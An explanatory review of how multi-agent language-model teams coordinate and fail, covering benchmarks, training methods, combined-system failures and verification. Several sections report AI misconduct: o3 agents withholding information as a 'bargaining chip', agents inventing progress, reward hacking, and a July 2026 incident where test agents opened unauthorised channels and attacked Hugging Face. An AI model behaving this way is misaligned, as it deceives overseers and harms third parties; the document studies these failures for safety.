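Treating a whole response as one action keeps the horizon short but makes the number of actions enormous. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹⁷ possible responses of 100 tokens. Treating each token as an action reduces the choices to 150,000 per step but lengthens the horizon.

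Dec-POMDPs also fit language-model agents poorly in other ways. Nobody can write down the transition probabilities for the web or a large codebase, so planners can't compute an upper bound. Researchers instead compare teams with a scripted policy or with one agent that has all the information. In both versions of the model, the reward depends only on the part of the state that the system can access, so a team can score well without giving users what they wanted. A Dec-POMDP also has a fixed set of agents, whereas real systems often start and stop agents during a task. A modeller can include inactive agents from the beginning, but only if the maximum number of agents is known.

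### Keeping quiet about what matters

Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to study how groups pool information. The facts shared by all members favour a wrong answer, but each member also has private facts that reveal the right answer when combined with the others' private facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks, mostly for four agents.

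In one task, four agents choose between three destinations. They all know that West City is across a bridge and has hotels with supplies, and that East Town is through a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers. They also all know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. In addition, one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. The right choice is North Hill, which also has a driveway.

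Li and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. After discussion, agents with partial information chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% as a single agent with all the facts.

To find out whether the agents were failing to share facts or to use them, Li and colleagues made every agent state everything it knew in the first round. Accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could use the facts once they had been shared.

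A less drastic protocol also helped. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then the agents voted. GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% on these 18 tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 72.7%, up from 17.3% without the protocol. The typical gain is probably smaller, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the full benchmark without any protocol.

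The prompts didn't mention that other agents might have different facts, which Dec-POMDP theory assumes the planner knows. On three of the tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents this raised their accuracy from around 20% to 36.7%. Telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, still well below the 73.3% they achieved individually with all the facts. People also had trouble with these three tasks, but discussion closed about 54% of the gap between their initial accuracy and their accuracy with full information, compared with 31% for GPT-4.1.

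Larger groups did worse. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents and by less than one point with seven. But groups of different sizes had different tasks, and each size above four had only five, so the tasks may explain some of the decline.

### Helping when it costs nothing

HiddenBench agents may not realise that a fact matters to anyone else. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes this difficulty in a game where ten copies of the same model hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always has two tasks that need four pieces each, and a public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request and send pieces freely, and a sender keeps a copy. Agents are prompted to maximise the whole group's revenue, but each agent's own revenue comes only from the tasks it submits.

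A simple script that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits every finished task completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Yadav and colleagues compared eight models from 2025 with this script. They also ran versions in which the system automatically made all the requests or automatically answered them. The table gives the number of completed tasks as a percentage of the script's total:

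| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

OpenAI's o3 nearly matched the script once replies were automatic, so it was clearly able to do the work. Its low score came from not sending information. Explicit talk of withholding or bargaining appeared in 39.3% of its private reasoning notes, and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", although the game has no trading. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, answered requests well but was bad at making them and at submitting tasks.

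Yadav and colleagues also attribute o3-mini's low score with automatic requests to withholding information, but this doesn't fit its behaviour in the normal game, where it answered 94.6% of requests truthfully and completed half as many tasks as the script. Automating the requests reduced its output by two thirds, so the automation must have changed how the agents behaved, perhaps by sending them too many requests.

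More capable models were not always more cooperative, as the comparison between o3 and o3-mini shows. The correlation between capability and cooperation was 0.16, but with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval ran from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, which is too wide to establish that the two are unrelated.

A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of the reward for a completed task, nearly tripled o3's output, to about 49% of the script's. Stating the script's three rules in the prompt doubled GPT-5-mini's output, to about 77% of the script's. Neither change had much effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already cooperated.

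### Using what others report

Free messages can lower the value a team achieves, even though they can't lower the best value it could achieve. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) tests this with a simulated four-legged robot and a humanoid doing household tasks. Each sees only part of the house and keeps its own map of rooms, furniture and objects. Only the humanoid can clean, fill, pour or switch things on.

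These are the results with Claude Sonnet:

| Communication | Tasks completed | Conflict rate | Messaging turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Sending a message uses a turn | 52.9% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Messages are free | 41.2% | 22.4% | 13.4 |

A conflict here means that both agents choose the same action on the same target. Judged by this measure alone, the talking agents look much better coordinated, yet they complete fewer tasks. Duplicated work evidently does little harm in these tasks, since the silent team succeeded most often despite a conflict rate of 94.1%. Claude Haiku and Mistral Large showed the same pattern when messages used up turns, although Mistral's success rate fell by only five points. (The researchers don't specify the versions of these models.)

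Neither agent had seen between 60% and 69% of the things they mentioned. Some were guesses about what they would find, and others were made up. The problem was that the agents treated these unfounded claims as information. One agent might plan around an imaginary object, its partner might confirm progress that never happened, and both would then stop with the task unfinished. When Dongre and Hakkani-Tür counted only references to things at least one agent had seen, dialogue did make the agents' maps more alike.

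Agents may also fail to combine accurate reports into a plan. *When LLM Agent Teams Fail at Topological Spatial Reasoning Under Partial Observability* (Gama, Diguet and Ranasinghe, 2026) tested teams of three agents that had to find and defuse five bombs. Every agent received the full map as text and could read a shared chat, but could see a bomb only when in the same room. With OpenAI's o4-mini, released in 2025, teams scored the maximum of 90 points on maps with up to 16 rooms. They averaged 83 points with 53 rooms and 20 with 100 rooms.

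Gama and colleagues attribute the drop to planning over long descriptions of the map. But they kept the limit at 100 rounds while the distances grew, and they didn't estimate what a perfect team could score in that time. They also didn't test a single agent, so the drop may reflect poor navigation by each agent as much as poor coordination.

In *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir (2026) tested agents that couldn't talk to each other. A language-model planner asked them questions one at a time and kept a shared record of their answers. The team had to solve a logic puzzle about who lives in which of four houses, with the clues divided among three agents. It solved the puzzle when the agents were language models, but got stuck when they were logic programs that drew only valid conclusions from their own clues.

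The successful agents broke the rules and got the right answer partly by guessing. When the instructions were in ordinary language, about 11% of their checked conclusions did not follow from the clues they were allowed to use. When the instructions were in a logical notation, the figure was 19%.

The planner should have succeeded with the logic programs as well. Each agent can make valid deductions from the published clues once the others have added enough to the shared record. For example, once the record shows that David can't live in the first house, Alice must, and another agent can conclude that the house is red. Asking every agent about every open question in turn is enough to solve the puzzle if the record applies the rule that no two houses share a value. Instead, the planner kept repeating similar questions. This is one puzzle with a few runs, but it shows why a correct final answer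 is weak evidence that a team has combined its knowledge properly.

### Choosing actions that fit together

Agents can also fail when no important facts are missing. In the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1965, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left and wait for a neighbour to give up the other, they wait forever, which is called a deadlock.

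A planner could avoid deadlock by giving the philosophers different local policies. Copies of the same model with the same prompt all have the same policy, so they can act differently only through randomness or some difference in their situations. If each of the five philosophers picks a side at random, the chance that they all pick the same side is 1 in 16.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, wrote the problem as a Dec-POMDP in which each agent sees only its own two forks. They counted an episode as deadlocked if every fork was in use and nobody had two, even for a single step, or if the agents ran out of time before eating enough. These are the results when everyone acts at once without messages:

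| Agent | Deadlocked episodes | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.3% | 0.303 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0.146 |

Every model deadlocked more often than agents that acted at random. But three of them produced about 50% more meals, so the deadlock rate alone makes them look worse than they were.

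Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several changes with Gemini 2.5 Flash. One round of messages before each action hardly helped, and 86.7% of episodes still deadlocked. When agents announce their plans simultaneously, they may discover a clash but have no chance to resolve it. With three rounds, none of the 20 episodes deadlocked, even though the agents did what they had announced only 76% of the time. Letting them remember earlier steps made no detectable difference.

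A short rule in the prompt prevented deadlocks as well as three rounds of messages did, and the agents ate more meals. Under this rule, even-numbered philosophers reached for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones reached for the left. The rule is a convention, and whoever wrote the prompt did the central planning by choosing it. Telling the agents to wait a random time before grabbing a fork also prevented deadlocks, but they ate much less.

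Increasing the group from five to ten philosophers cut the deadlock rate to 10%. A single philosopher who breaks the pattern can prevent a deadlock, and a group of ten is more likely to include one. This doesn't mean that larger groups are generally easier to coordinate.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested newer models in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026). The agents took turns in a random order for five rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. The rules changed from the earlier tests, so the results aren't directly comparable. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

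The main finding is that a model can score well on the reward without any of its philosophers eating. Mistral-Small 24B, a small model, scored 0.827 this way, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 0.866. The reward gives 1 point for avoiding deadlock and up to 0.5 for meals, and subtracts 0.3 times the variance in how many meals each philosopher has eaten. With five philosophers and five rounds, the first meal adds 0.02 but subtracts 0.048 for unfairness, so it lowers the total. Hasan and BusiReddyGari trained Qwen3-14B on this reward in a single short run, after which its philosophers ate less and its reward did not change significantly.

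### One agent or several?

A single agent with all the observations can, in theory, do at least as well as any team, but a language model may not use all that information well, so a team can sometimes do better.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several types of team, using nine models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each arrangement the same tools and a similar total amount of computation. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In centralized teams, an orchestrator agent divided up the work and checked the results. In decentralized teams, the agents debated until they agreed.

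| Task | Single agent's score | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

The last three columns show changes relative to the single agent's score. Financial analysis divides naturally into separate lines of research. Crafting an item, however, requires a few steps in a fixed order, and the whole inventory is visible to every agent, so splitting the work only uses up turns. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item, while a team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory.

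Teams also did 2% to 15% worse than single agents at fixing software bugs. Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In the office tasks, however, decentralized teams improved on a single agent's score of 62.9%.

They also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. These figures, estimated from the agents' logs, measure the extra work caused by coordination failures. The task failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

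The decentralized teams exchange messages freely and the centralized ones have a controller at run time, so the labels don't match those for Dec-POMDPs. The independent teams are closest to decentralized execution in the Dec-POMDP sense, and did worse than the other two kinds of team on all four tasks in the table.

### Training on a shared reward

Most of these agents had no training in working together. Liu, Liang and colleagues developed a method for this, called multi-agent group relative policy optimization (MAGRPO). The team attempts the same task several times, and each attempt g gets an advantage

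A(g) = R(g) − average R

where R is the total reward from that point on. Training makes every agent's responses more likely in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely in the others. If four attempts earn 4, 2, 1 and 1, the advantages are 2, 0, −1 and −1. Both members of a two-agent team are then encouraged to repeat what they did in the first attempt, even if one of them contributed nothing useful. After training, each agent acts on its own prompt and history.

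In the main coding test, one agent wrote a helper function while the other wrote the main function. They were both copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model from 2024. On problems that were easy to divide, the code passed these shares of the tests:

| Method | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Two prompted agents, no communication | 40.1% |
| Two prompted agents, each revising after seeing the other's draft | 41.9% |
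| Two prompted agents, one writing after the other | 55.2% |
| One larger model (7B) | 63.4% |
| The larger model after training | 66.7% |
| Two agents after MAGRPO, no communication | 71.2% |
| Two agents after MAGRPO, with error reports and a second attempt | 75.0% |

Letting both prompted agents revise at the same time hardly helped, because each adapted to a draft that the other was about to change. On ordinary programming problems, the trained pair without error reports passed 61.6% of tests, while the larger untrained model passed 64.8%. Joint training therefore clearly outperformed prompting the same two agents, but it beat a single larger model only when the work was easy to divide.

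MAGRPO also raised scores in writing tasks. When summarising posts, scores rose from about 22% for prompted pairs to 94.5% with MAGRPO. But the reward measured features such as the relative lengths of the two summaries, their shared vocabulary and the number of linking words, and agents can learn to score well on these without writing better summaries.

The number of responses needed for repeated sampling grows quickly with the number of turns. If two agents try four joint responses at every point in a four-turn conversation, they must generate 680 responses for one task. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with CoLLM-CC, which uses a shared critic during training, as MAPPO does. A single run through the conversation then needs only eight responses.

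All the methods did about equally well on one-turn writing tasks. CoLLM-CC did better on coding and on building in Minecraft, where rewards were rarer or tasks lasted longer. A version with a separate critic for each agent failed to converge on those tasks, because each critic had to predict the reward while the other agent was changing. According to slides by Liu, Chen and colleagues, the longest tasks had four turns and the models had at most four billion parameters.

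Chen and colleagues added a small network that keeps a running summary of what each agent has observed and been told. During training, it learns to predict hidden facts about the task and the partner's next action. This resembles the beliefs over the state and the partner's history that Nair and colleagues used in the tiger problem, but the network learns a compact approximation. The results below are success rates, or scores for matching the correct answer in the two research tasks:

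| Task | One prompted agent | Prompted team (better of two) | One trained agent | Trained team | Trained team with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources | 0% | 0% | 70.1% | 78.4% | 92.8% |
| Building a bridge | 0% | 0% | 30.1% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| Research across languages | 45.0% | 37.3% | 51.9% | 45.1% | 53.2% |
| Research from several sources | 11.3% | 18.0% | 19.7% | 47.6% | 58.5% |
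| Using a phone | 33.3% | 33.0% | 55.8% | 59.2% | 77.5% |
| Organising files | 53.8% | 25.3% | 66.9% | 58.9% | 73.0% |

Prompting two agents instead of one helped in only one of the six tasks. In the file task, one agent could read files but not change them, while the other could change them but not look at them. The second agent had to wait for the first to find and report each path, so a single agent that could do both had an advantage. Training the team with summaries more than made up for this, but the trained single agent had no summaries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having two agents. The test sets were also small, with three maps for building bridges and 13 problems for organising files.

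## How can the whole fail when every agent does its job?

Many of the language-model teams above failed because individual members did something wrong, such as withholding a fact or reporting an object that wasn't there. A team can also suffer a combined-system failure, which is a harm or loss that arises from the agents' joint behaviour even though each agent meets its own specification.

### An account that four agents can overdraw

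Suppose several agents pay bills from one account that holds 100. Each one reads the balance and spends 30 if the balance is at least 60. A lone agent spends 30 twice, reads 40 and stops. It can never take the account below 30, because it never spends from a balance under 60.

Now suppose four agents read the balance at the same moment. Each sees 100 and spends 30, so the account ends at −20. Each agent followed the rule and read the correct balance, but none could see that the other three were about to spend.

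The result can be worse. If one agent spends first and all four then read 70, the account ends at −50. With n agents and a starting balance of at least 60, the rule guarantees only that the balance stays at or above

60 − 30n

No agent approves a payment after reading a balance below 60. But just before the balance drops below 60, up to n agents may have approved payments they haven't made yet. The lowest balance the system can guarantee is therefore 30 with one agent, 0 with two and −60 with four.

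A single faulty agent might do just as much damage, but only that agent would need repair. If a bug made it spend at a balance of 40, the account would fall to 10, and fixing the bug would restore the guarantee. If it instead wrote a false balance of 100 into a shared record, agents with no bugs would overspend, but it would still be the only faulty agent.

Some diagnostic tools are built on the assumption that an agent is always at fault. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentLocate, which attributes a failure to a specific agent and to the earliest decisive step. In the shared account example, the obvious candidate for that step is the withdrawal that takes the balance below zero. But which agent makes that withdrawal depends on timing, and that agent follows the same rule as all the others.

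Whether the definition applies depends on how the designer writes the specifications. If each agent's specification were "the account must never fall below 30", all four would have violated it. But no agent can be sure of meeting that requirement, because the balance also depends on what the others do. The term is most useful when each specification covers only what its agent can achieve with its own information and actions.

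### Five mechanisms

A combined system can fail because of different parts of the Dec-POMDP model. In the last column of this table, we assume that every agent is perfectly aligned with the shared goal, meaning its only aim is to maximize the team's reward.

| Mechanism | Feature of the model | With perfect alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Stale or private information | Each agent acts on its own local history | Remains |
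| Incompatible conventions | Several joint policies are good, but their parts don't mix | Remains |
| Local rewards that omit a shared cost | Separate rewards replace the team's reward | Disappears |
| Feedback loops | One agent's action changes what the others observe next | Remains |
| Correlated errors | The agents' mistakes are not independent | Remains |

The account fails through stale information. By the time an agent spends, the balance it read may no longer be the real one.

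Conventions can clash even when every agent's information is correct. Suppose one agent takes silence for consent and goes ahead if nobody replies within an hour. Its partner comes from a team where silence means refusal. Either convention works in a team that shares it, but together they lead the first agent to do things its partner has refused. The two tiger agents with different rules for opening a door lost reward in the same way.

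Suppose four agents share a server, and each counts only its own reward. Each job earns its sender 10 but slows everyone down, which lowers each agent's reward by 4, including the sender's. Sending a job therefore gains the sender 10 − 4 = 6, so all four send one, and each ends up with 10 − 16 = −6. An agent that counted the whole team's reward wouldn't send its job, because the job lowers the team's total by 6.

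A feedback loop can start when agents retry requests that are taking too long. Retrying is sensible for one agent, but every retry adds to the load on the server, which slows more requests and causes more retries.

Correlated errors matter most when agents are supposed to check each other. Suppose three agents review every invoice, and each misses one bad invoice in 20. If their errors are independent, one bad invoice in 8,000 gets past all three. If they are copies of one model and miss the same invoices, one in 20 does. In both cases, each reviewer is as accurate as its specification requires.

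Aligning the agents' goals removes only the omitted cost, because an agent can want the right outcome without knowing what the others know or are about to do. Even if the four agents with the account cared only about keeping it solvent, they would still need rules that fit together. Finding the best set of rules can be extremely hard even for a team that agrees completely about its goal.

### Sorting failures by the agents' goals

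Agents with different goals can fail in further ways. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three kinds of failure:

- Miscoordination, in which agents fail to cooperate although they have the same goal.
- Conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- Collusion, in which agents cooperate where people don't want them to, for example by keeping prices high in a market.

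The server example is a conflict in this sense, although a designer could cause it accidentally by rewarding each agent for its own jobs. Hammond and colleagues also point out that aligning each agent with the person it works for doesn't prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge.

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" separately lists seven risk factors that are largely independent of the agents' goals. Three of them cover most of the mechanisms above. Information asymmetries include private information, network effects include correlated failures among similar agents, and destabilising dynamics include feedback loops. The other four are selection pressures, problems of commitment and trust, security weaknesses between agents, and emergent agency, in which a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has.

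This classification covers more than cases where the whole fails although every agent does its job. It also includes deliberate attacks and errors that spread from one faulty agent, and Hammond and colleagues say that the factors may overlap. It describes what could go wrong, with examples, but doesn't estimate how often each kind of failure happens.

### A cloud outage with the same flaw as the account

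In October 2025, a failure like the one in the shared account disrupted a large part of Amazon's cloud-computing service, AWS, though no AI agents were involved. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the programs that update the network addresses of DynamoDB, a widely used database.

One program regularly writes a new plan for these addresses. Three identical workers in different locations put the plans into effect, independently of one another, so that the system keeps running if one of them fails. Before it starts, a worker checks once that its plan is newer than the one in force. The sequence of events was as follows:

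1. One worker passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, another worker put a much newer plan into effect and started deleting old ones.
3. The delayed worker, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The other worker's clean-up deleted this old plan, which was now the one in use.

That removed every address for the database's regional entry point, and the system couldn't repair itself. Checking before acting, retrying after a delay and deleting old plans are all reasonable, and each worker did what its designers had built it to do.

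Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but feedback loops made the outage last more than 14 hours. AWS's server-management system had to renew its links with a huge number of physical machines. The renewals took so long that they timed out, which added more renewals to the queue. Another system, which checks whether machines are healthy, tested new ones before their network settings had arrived. Working machines failed the test, dropped out of service, passed the next test and came back. This increased the load on the checking system and slowed it down, which caused AWS's automation to take more capacity out of service.

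### The stock-market crash of May 2010

The best-documented older case involves traders with different goals. On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the official account by staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC.

At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program was designed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within seconds, were among the first buyers.

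Volume is a bad guide to how much a market can absorb when traders pass the same contracts around. In 14 seconds at the worst of the crash, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the official report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Under the 9% rule, 27,000 contracts of volume would trigger the sale of another 2,430.

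By 2:45:28, offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they had nearly recovered. Meanwhile, over 20,000 trades in other securities had gone through at prices at least 60% above or below those of about 20 minutes earlier.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders followed their normal strategies during the crash, with the same relationship between their trading and price changes as on the three previous days. The slower market makers did change their behaviour. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

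Whether every agent "did its job" is debatable. The selling program worked as its designers intended, but ignoring the price looks like a poor rule for a sale that large. The high-frequency traders had no duty to keep the market stable, and they would have acted differently if they had all shared that goal. The crash therefore combined a feedback loop with a shared harm that no agent's reward took into account.

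### What goes wrong in language-model teams

Researchers have examined failures of language-model teams by reading their traces, the records of everything the agents wrote and did. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. Six experts studied 150 of them and developed a list of 14 types of failure. Their agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the remaining traces, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77. The failures fell into three groups:

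| Group | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| System design, such as unclear roles or repeated steps | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% |
| Checking of the result | 23.5% |

The middle row overstates the role of interaction. Its largest type, at 13.2% of all failures, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which is a fault within one agent. The row's other types make up 19.1% of all failures, and even those are often individual mistakes, such as ignoring what another agent said. The taxonomy is useful for debugging, but it can't show how often teams fail even though every member meets its specification.

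A label also doesn't establish a cause. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checking appeared in 66% of failures and 14% of successes, so it probably matters. Repeated steps appeared in 71% of failures but also in 59% of successes. (The paper also gives a share of 32.3% for misalignment between agents. This matches the original figure so exactly that it is probably a copy rather than a replication.)

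*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication failures that emerge while agents deliberate over several rounds. A failure can have more than one label, because several causes may interact. But the study concentrated on discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show whether successful teams had the same problems.

In the tests reported in *MAESTRO* (2026), about 75% of failures were answers that looked plausible but were unusable, and the other 25% produced an explicit error.

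### Twelve hundred agents that were supposed to be alone

The largest known incident with interacting AI agents happened in July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. The company had started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, based its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts.

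Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents with such tasks were already looking for ways to cheat before they found each other, so the interaction didn't start the misbehaviour. OpenAI's explanation also starts with the individual agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, the company blamed patterns that included reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the test's designers didn't intend), persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and unauthorised communication.

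Because the agents could communicate, some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances and passed the results to the others. The interaction also drew agents into the attack. Of 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when it began, over 90% quickly joined. METR is less sure how much the coordination helped overall, since some of it may have been a distraction, and the agents never found a general way to fool the scoring program during the period METR studied.

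This was closer to collusion than to a combined-system failure in the strict sense, because the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. The group's extra abilities are an example of what Hammond and colleagues call emergent agency. The isolation failed in a way one might expect from Witsenhausen's problem. The agents had no message channel, but each could see traces the others left in a shared store of software packages.

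OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents posted over 18,000 messages on a German programming site. If that is right, the agents' communication itself caused the harm by disrupting the site. The entry is a short AI-generated summary, so its details are uncertain.

### Are these just software faults?

A software engineer could reasonably object that little of this is new. AWS attributes its outage to a "latent race condition", the standard name for an error that depends on the timing of separate processes. The shared account has a race condition too, and programmers have studied such errors since at least the 1960s.

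Many failures of language-model teams are even more ordinary. *MASLab* (2025) examined one framework that did unusually badly with a particular model and found that, on two of three benchmarks, over half of its errors were failures to produce text in the required format. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that a given system tends to fail in the same few ways, which is also true of conventional software.

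The objection is right that the account and the outage involved software faults, but a software fault isn't necessarily a fault in any one agent. An engineer who examined a single AWS worker without considering the others' delays and deletions could easily have approved it.

It is less convincing for the July 2026 incident. Conventional programs normally interact through channels that somebody wrote into them, so an engineer can list the channels and check each one for problems, but OpenAI's agents invented their own. Copies of a language model can also share a blind spot that appears nowhere in their code.

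Lorin Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex software, accepts that AI agents are software and finds that alarming. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), he discusses a proposal to let agents respond to outages before any human does. He compares this to automating a control system with what may be the most complex software ever built. Much simpler automation made the AWS outage worse, and engineers had to turn off the automatic response to failed health checks to get working machines back into service.

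## How can failures of the combined system be found?

Watching every agent separately, or even every pair of agents, can miss a failure of the combined system completely. Suppose three agents each output a random bit in every round. In the safe system, they produce 000, 011, 101 or 110 with equal probability, so the sum is always even. In the failing system, they produce 001, 010, 100 or 111, so the sum is always odd. (Bits can be linked like this if they depend on signals from a common source.)

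| What a monitor sees | Safe system | Failing system |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agent | 0 or 1, half the time each | 0 or 1, half the time each |
| Any two agents | 00, 01, 10 or 11, a quarter of the time each | 00, 01, 10 or 11, a quarter of the time each |
| All three agents | Always an even sum | Always an odd sum |

The middle row follows because, for any two agents, each list contains every combination of their bits exactly once. A monitor that collected only pairwise statistics could not identify the system even after a million rounds, while one that saw all three agents together could do so after a single round. Measures that compare two agents at a time, such as private information flow and directed action information, would not detect the difference either. The same construction works for 50 agents, where even a monitor that sees 49 of them cannot identify the system.

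### Computing the probability of failure

If every agent follows a fixed finite-state controller, the environment's state and the agents' current controller nodes determine the probabilities of what happens next. The whole system is then a Markov chain, which moves between states at random with no decisions left to make. Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that such a chain ever reaches a bad state. As *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (2013) explains, this means solving a system of linear equations:

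x(s) = Σ Pr(s′ | s) × x(s′)

Here x(s) is the probability of failure starting from state s. It is 1 if s is already bad and 0 if failure is impossible from s.

The shared account starts at 100, and an agent that reads a balance of at least 60 spends 30. There are three agents, and a random one acts at each step. If it has a payment waiting, it makes the payment. Otherwise, it reads the balance and approves a payment if the balance is at least 60. A fourth payment would overdraw the account.

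Once one payment has gone through and all three agents have another waiting, an overdraft is certain. If only two agents have a payment waiting, there is a 2/3 chance that one of them acts next. That lowers the balance to 40, so nobody approves anything more and the account ends at 10. Otherwise the third agent also approves a payment, so the probability of failure from this state is 1/3. Solving the equations for the other states gives a failure probability of 20/81, or 24.7%, from the start. The probability is zero with two agents and 46.9% with four.

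The combined system is hard to check because its number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents. If every tiger agent has a six-node controller, two agents make 2 × 6² = 72 combinations of nodes and tiger positions, ten make 121 million, and twenty make 7 × 10¹⁵. *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)* (2026) describes it as unlikely that any tool on an ordinary computer can avoid this growth in general. According to *Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2020), a probabilistic checker also normally has to keep the whole state space and many numerical values in memory, whereas non-probabilistic checkers can often explore the state space as they go.

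Merging states that behave alike can help. In the account example, only the number of agents with payments waiting matters. For fifty agents, merging states with the same number reduces about 10¹⁵ combinations to 51 possible counts.

Language-model agents have no small controller that a tool could check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no study among those it covered that applied standard probabilistic model checking to such agents' plans. One system in the survey instead estimates a Markov chain from the agents' recorded behaviour. Its results hold for the estimated chain, which may omit behaviour missing from the records.

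*Agentproof* (2026) checks only the workflow graph, which shows the possible orders of steps, and not what the models write. It can establish, for example, whether a human review always comes between two sensitive actions, and it takes less than a second for graphs with up to 5,000 nodes. But a graph could pass a check that every agent reads the balance before paying, and the agents could still overdraw the account.

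### Proving safety one part at a time

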